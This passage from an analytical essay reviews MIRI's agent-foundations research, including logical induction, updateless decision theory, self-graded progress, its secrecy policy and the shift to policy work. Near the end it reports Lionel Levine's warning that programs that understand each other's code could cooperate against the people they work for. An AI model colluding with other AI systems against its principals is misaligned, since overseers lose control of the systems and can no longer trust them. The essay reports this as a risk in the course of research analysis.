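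Proposing the definition is harder to hand over. A proof can show that a definition of counterfactuals lets an agent cross the bridge, but not that it captures what people mean by a choice or helps explain anything about a trained network. Researchers disagree about such questions, as they do about Newcomb's problem, so developers would have no agreed answers to train a model on. If they rewarded the model for answers that experts liked, it might only learn to please experts. Shah's plan could still work if people find it easier to recognise a good concept than to invent one. Students now learn Cantor's ideas about infinity without much trouble, which is encouraging. But his contemporaries argued for decades over whether those ideas were sound, and developers who want to build the next system may not wait that long.

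## What the research produced and how MIRI judged it

MIRI had similar trouble judging its own ideas. A working machine cannot show that a theory is good if nobody is meant to run the theory. In the 2018 update, Soares admitted that for the time being people had to recognise deconfusion "mostly via abstract arguments", with few demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible. He thought deconfusion was hard to show even in a paper, because the answer tends to sound obvious once the confusion is gone. He also knew of no place in AI to publish a report that researchers had become a little less confused.

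He did give a list of MIRI's successes:

| On Soares's list | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| AI accidents as an important risk | An argument that other people came to accept |
| Aligned AI as possible in principle | An argument that agents tend to keep their goals |
| Corrigibility, the Löbian obstacle, subsystem alignment | Early statements of open problems |
| Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory | Theories of choice |
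| Logical induction | A method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements |
| Reflective oracles | An idealised device that lets agents reason about equally powerful agents |
| Cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma | Theorems about programs such as FairBot |

People usually illustrate the argument about goals with a story about Gandhi. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it. An AI that cares about people would likewise have a reason not to rewrite itself into one that doesn't.

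Parts of the list overstate what MIRI achieved. Updateless decision theory came from Wei Dai, who did not work at MIRI. Stating a problem that people had missed is real progress, but it is hard to judge how much. Developers now train AIs for corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct them, but they might have wanted it without MIRI's work. Philosophers dispute whether functional decision theory is an advance. Logical induction is a better test, because we can say quite exactly what people lacked before it and had afterwards.

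### Logical induction

Most people would say there is about a 10% chance that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this answer, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In formal logic, 1 + 1 = 2 implies every true statement of mathematics. So if the digit is a 7, anyone who obeys the rule must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before doing the calculation.

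People had known about this difficulty since at least 1950, when the statistician I. J. Good suggested a weaker rule. Later writers proposed other rules and collected properties that a good reasoner should have. But as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues wrote in *Logical Induction* (2016), it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Each day the reasoner announces its prices and has to buy or sell at them, while a slow process keeps proving theorems. A trader is any strategy that a computer can work out efficiently, and it exploits the reasoner if it makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The reasoner is a logical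 inductor if no trader can exploit it.

Suppose a program gives a single number for each input but takes years to run. One share pays $1 if the answer for input 7 is 0, and another pays $1 if it is 1. If both cost 60 cents, a trader can sell one of each for $1.20. At most one of the answers is right, so the trader will owe at most $1 and keep at least 20 cents. If the same mispricing occurred for every input, the trader's profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to make such prices add up to no more than about $1, long before anyone has run the program.

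A similar argument applies to the digits of pi. If the market keeps charging 20 cents for "this digit is a 7", a trader who sells the shares will gain 20 cents nine times out of ten and lose 80 cents the rest of the time, an average profit of 10 cents. The trader can grow its wealth without limit by keeping each bet small compared with its savings. So if no efficient method can predict the distant digits, a logical inductor's price for these shares has to settle near 10 cents.

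Garrabrant and colleagues also showed how to compute such prices. Their algorithm works through a list of all the efficient traders, gives each a limited budget and combines them into one firm. Every day it looks for prices at which the firm can make almost nothing. For example, if the firm would buy a share below 50 cents and sell it above 50 cents, the algorithm sets the price at 50 cents. The amount the firm can make halves each day, so its total profit never exceeds $1. If any trader could make unlimited profits, the firm would too, so no trader can.

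This single requirement produces many of the properties that people had been listing separately. Logical inductors learn statistical patterns, come to know their own beliefs, and trust their future beliefs more than their present ones. They can also handle a statement that its own price today is below 50 cents. At 40 cents the statement would be true and worth buying, and at 60 cents it would be false and worth selling. Over time, the price of such statements settles so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can profit from the difference.

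Soares was more excited by the change than by the algorithm. He wrote that a few years earlier nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and now they could. He called this a clue to why mathematicians say "probably", though not a full answer. The question also interested some mathematicians outside MIRI. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), a post on the group mathematics blog The n-Category Café, pointed out that number theorists already use rules of thumb to guess how often certain statements are true, and asked how anyone could judge whether such guesses are reasonable.

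Logical induction comes closer to Cantor's work on infinity than anything else on the list. It gives an exact answer to a real puzzle, and anyone with the training can check the proofs. But its results are mostly about what happens in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so it could price every statement at 3 cents for the first trillion days. They called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it wastes computing power and does not select which questions to work on.

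### Early beliefs and updateless choice

The weakness matters most when people try to combine logical induction with decision theory. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best according to its early beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs may be worthless.

In the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a distant digit of pi, Omega asks for its $100 if the digit is odd. If the agent's early price for "odd" is 50 cents, a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. If the price is 99.9 cents, the policy is worth 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90, and the agent refuses. The definition of a logical inductor permits either price on any early day.

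The agent could think for a while before it fixes the beliefs it will use, but nobody has a rule for when it should stop. If it thinks for too long, it will have worked out the digit and will have no reason to pay.

Demski thought there was a deeper mismatch between logical induction, MIRI's best theory of logical uncertainty, and updateless decision theory, the decision theory that most needed one. Updateless decision theory was designed for an agent whose first beliefs already contain everything it might learn. Such an agent can plan for every possibility in advance, and learning only rules possibilities out. A logical inductor adds structure to its beliefs as it learns, and its early beliefs are too crude for this kind of planning.

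### MIRI's predictions and grades

MIRI also tried to measure its progress. At the start of each year Soares predicted how much the institute would achieve in each area, and he and Garrabrant later graded the results. On their scale, 1 meant limited progress, 3 modest and 5 sizable. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives the figures, with the prediction before the arrow here and the grade after it:

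| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learning about a world one is part of | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Trusting more intelligent successors | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 |
| Tolerating the makers' errors | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Specifying good goals | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 |

Eight of the fifteen predictions were exactly right, including all three for decision theory. The average error was 0.9 points, compared with 1.1 for predicting a 3 every time. In 2018 Garrabrant took over the predictions and merged the last three areas in the table into one. MIRI itself pointed out that this makes the record look better, because some of the errors cancel out.

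These figures show that MIRI's researchers could partly predict how they would rate their own work a year later. They don't show whether the work was good, because the researchers graded it themselves. The reviewers Open Philanthropy asked to read MIRI's papers were less impressed. The scale also measures how much progress was made in a year, not how much remained to be done, so three years of modest progress on decision theory could be most of what the problem required or only a small part of it.

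### Research in private

The grades left out research that MIRI did not expect to publish soon. This omission became much larger after MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them.

Soares gave several reasons. MIRI was in a hurry, and writing for outsiders took time. Half-finished ideas were of little use to anyone else, as Faraday's notebooks were to most scientists before Maxwell. The reason he discussed at greatest length was that an insight about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and that nobody could tell in advance which insights would.

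He explained this by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number. If a square's side is between 1.9 and 2.1 metres, its area is between 3.61 and 4.41 square metres. This helps people avoid errors but doesn't make computers any faster, so its inventor could safely tell everyone about it. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. If MIRI's results turned out to be more like probability theory, publishing them might do harm.

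Researchers who worried about this also held back from having ideas. MIRI found that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. Even before the policy, MIRI had checked that logical induction was safe to release, a precaution Salamon called paranoid.

Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and persuade donors, and he thought it would face most of these difficulties in full. Donors were meanwhile giving more. MIRI spent $2.1 million in 2017 and $3.5 million in 2018, according to MIRI (2018), and $7.7 million in 2020. As the budget more than tripled, outsiders saw a smaller share of the work it paid for. For example, Soares said that he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem and that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually," but nobody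 outside MIRI could judge the solution in the meantime.

Secrecy was a reasonable choice for people who believed their ideas might be dangerous, but it suited this research poorly because progress was already hard to see. Private results can't make anyone outside less confused, and they can't get the kind of criticism that showed, for instance, how the chicken rule fails at Troll Bridge.

### The change of course

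The private research was mostly the engineering work that MIRI had begun in 2017 to develop new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand than trained neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too difficult, or the theory behind it was wrong. MIRI gave it up partly because it was moving too slowly for the time he thought was left.

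This statement was about the new directions rather than decision theory, and the public work continued. MIRI picked out Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames as two especially interesting results from 2020. A Cartesian frame is a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's options as columns, and a possible world in every cell. We can describe the same situation with many such tables, depending on where we draw the line around the agent. For example, we can treat a football team as one agent or as eleven. The theory studies how these descriptions are related, so it does not have to assume a boundary between agent and world as AIXI does.

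By 2022 the pessimism was broader. Bensinger reported that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed, and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to pursue themselves. He added that the research was still producing results, but too slowly to make a difference.

MIRI tried one more large project, which paid writers to produce training data for language models. It offered more than $1 million and hoped to attract somebody who could run the project. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the project was closing. Nobody suitable had come forward to run it, and advances in machine learning had made the data less useful than it would have been in 2022.

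In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time, but the public reaction to ChatGPT had made it a little more hopeful that governments might act. In June it said that the agent foundations team would leave, because Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that such work could yield significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered changing the team's focus or keeping it as a separate group with its own funding, and called its work "stellar". Demski wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. At the end of the year MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

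Since then MIRI has campaigned for a worldwide halt. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. That November, MIRI's governance team proposed a treaty that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some AI research (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced a daily news service about AI and mentioned six new papers on governance, but no new work on decision theory.

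Not everyone at MIRI regards the old research as a failure. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a potential donor asked which past projects had been big successes, and how MIRI could tell. An employee, giving a personal opinion, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The same employee said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, though it had been the right bet. The agent foundations team's influence on discussions of agency is some evidence that people found its ideas useful for thinking, but weaker evidence that the ideas are correct, since most people in those discussions already shared MIRI's interests.

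### Who continues the work

In 2026 Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant began working together again on a new team at Resolution, a nonprofit founded that year by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and a smaller group called Timaeus. Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, describes the plan as continuing in the spirit of MIRI's team. One project, on trust, follows *Understanding Trust*, the 2025 paper by Demski and two colleagues about agents and their successors. Another builds on Eisenstat's 2025 theory of "condensation", which is about how to sort information into concepts so that one can answer a question by consulting only a few of them. A third is a search for better foundations for game theory.

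Gillen's team thinks its research is unlikely to be very useful if somebody builds superintelligence soon, and Gillen considers efforts to slow AI down generally more important. Gillen hopes AI can speed up the research but isn't sure how much it will help.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant of $108 million, with another $52 million to follow if hiring goes well and the organisation needs the computing power. The total is more than four times what MIRI spent from 2019 to 2023, although Resolution will divide it among many kinds of research. Resolution also plans to publish quickly and openly by default, after checking for possible misuse, which is nearly the reverse of MIRI's policy. It judges that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory, which include MIRI, has yet changed how the most advanced neural networks work.

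Other researchers have taken up the work on programs that read each other's code. *Math for AI safety*, Lionel Levine's survey for mathematicians, reports that Duclaux and colleagues have computer-checked the proofs that programs like FairBot cooperate. Levine asks how long a FairBot has to search to find its proof, which nobody has worked out for a real pair of programs. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer study programs that simulate their opponent instead of looking for proofs. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each occasionally acts without simulating the other. If the chance of this is 5% at every level, the chain of simulations ends after 20 levels on average. Levine also suggests that an agent could use logical induction to estimate what an unfamiliar program will do before it can prove anything. But he warns that programs that understand each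 other this well could cooperate against the people they work for.

Some people with no particular link to MIRI also support starting with definitions. Researchers from cryptography and other fields founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) to define safety exactly and then design systems that provably meet that definition. They point out that cryptographers once turned vague ideas about secrecy into definitions that engineers could use. However, they want to define what a safe system must do, which they can work on without first settling what a rational choice is.

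### Three explanations

MIRI attributes the outcome mainly to running out of time. Language models improved faster than the theory did, and MIRI stopped the research while praising its quality. But research can be too slow either because the deadline is near or because the problem is hard. MIRI published its agenda in December 2014 and logical induction less than two years later. If five more steps of that size had followed at the same pace, the last would have come in about 2025, but they did not. MIRI graded its progress on logical uncertainty at 5 in both 2015 and 2016, but only 2 in 2017.

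This suggests that the problem was harder than the early success made it look. Logical induction answered one question but exposed another, about which early beliefs an updateless agent should use, and logical counterfactuals are still an open problem. The lower grade isn't conclusive, though, because MIRI moved much of its effort to the new engineering work in 2017. Outsiders can't assess Soares's other suspicion, that MIRI had carried out that work badly, while the details remain private.

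The remaining explanation is that the argument was wrong, and that clearer concepts of this kind would not help people align AI even if they had them. Logical induction offers a limited test, since people have had it for ten years. No AI developer is known to have used it to make a trained network safer or easier to understand. Soares never expected developers to run it, but he did expect coherent concepts to spread quickly, and this one has spread mainly among theorists. By contrast, many alignment researchers adopted the terms of a 2019 paper on learned optimisation by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, including Garrabrant. That paper was also deconfusion, but it dealt with Soares's question of when training produces a system with goals of its own, rather than with decision theory.

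A defender of MIRI can answer that logical induction was only one part of a theory, and that calculus would not have got anyone to the Moon without the law of gravitation. That is possible, and Resolution's team may help to settle it. If they make rapid progress with more money and help from AI systems, MIRI was probably right that it mainly lacked time. If they get stuck on the same questions, the problem itself is the more likely obstacle. If they answer the questions and AI developers still find no use for the answers, the argument for the research was wrong.
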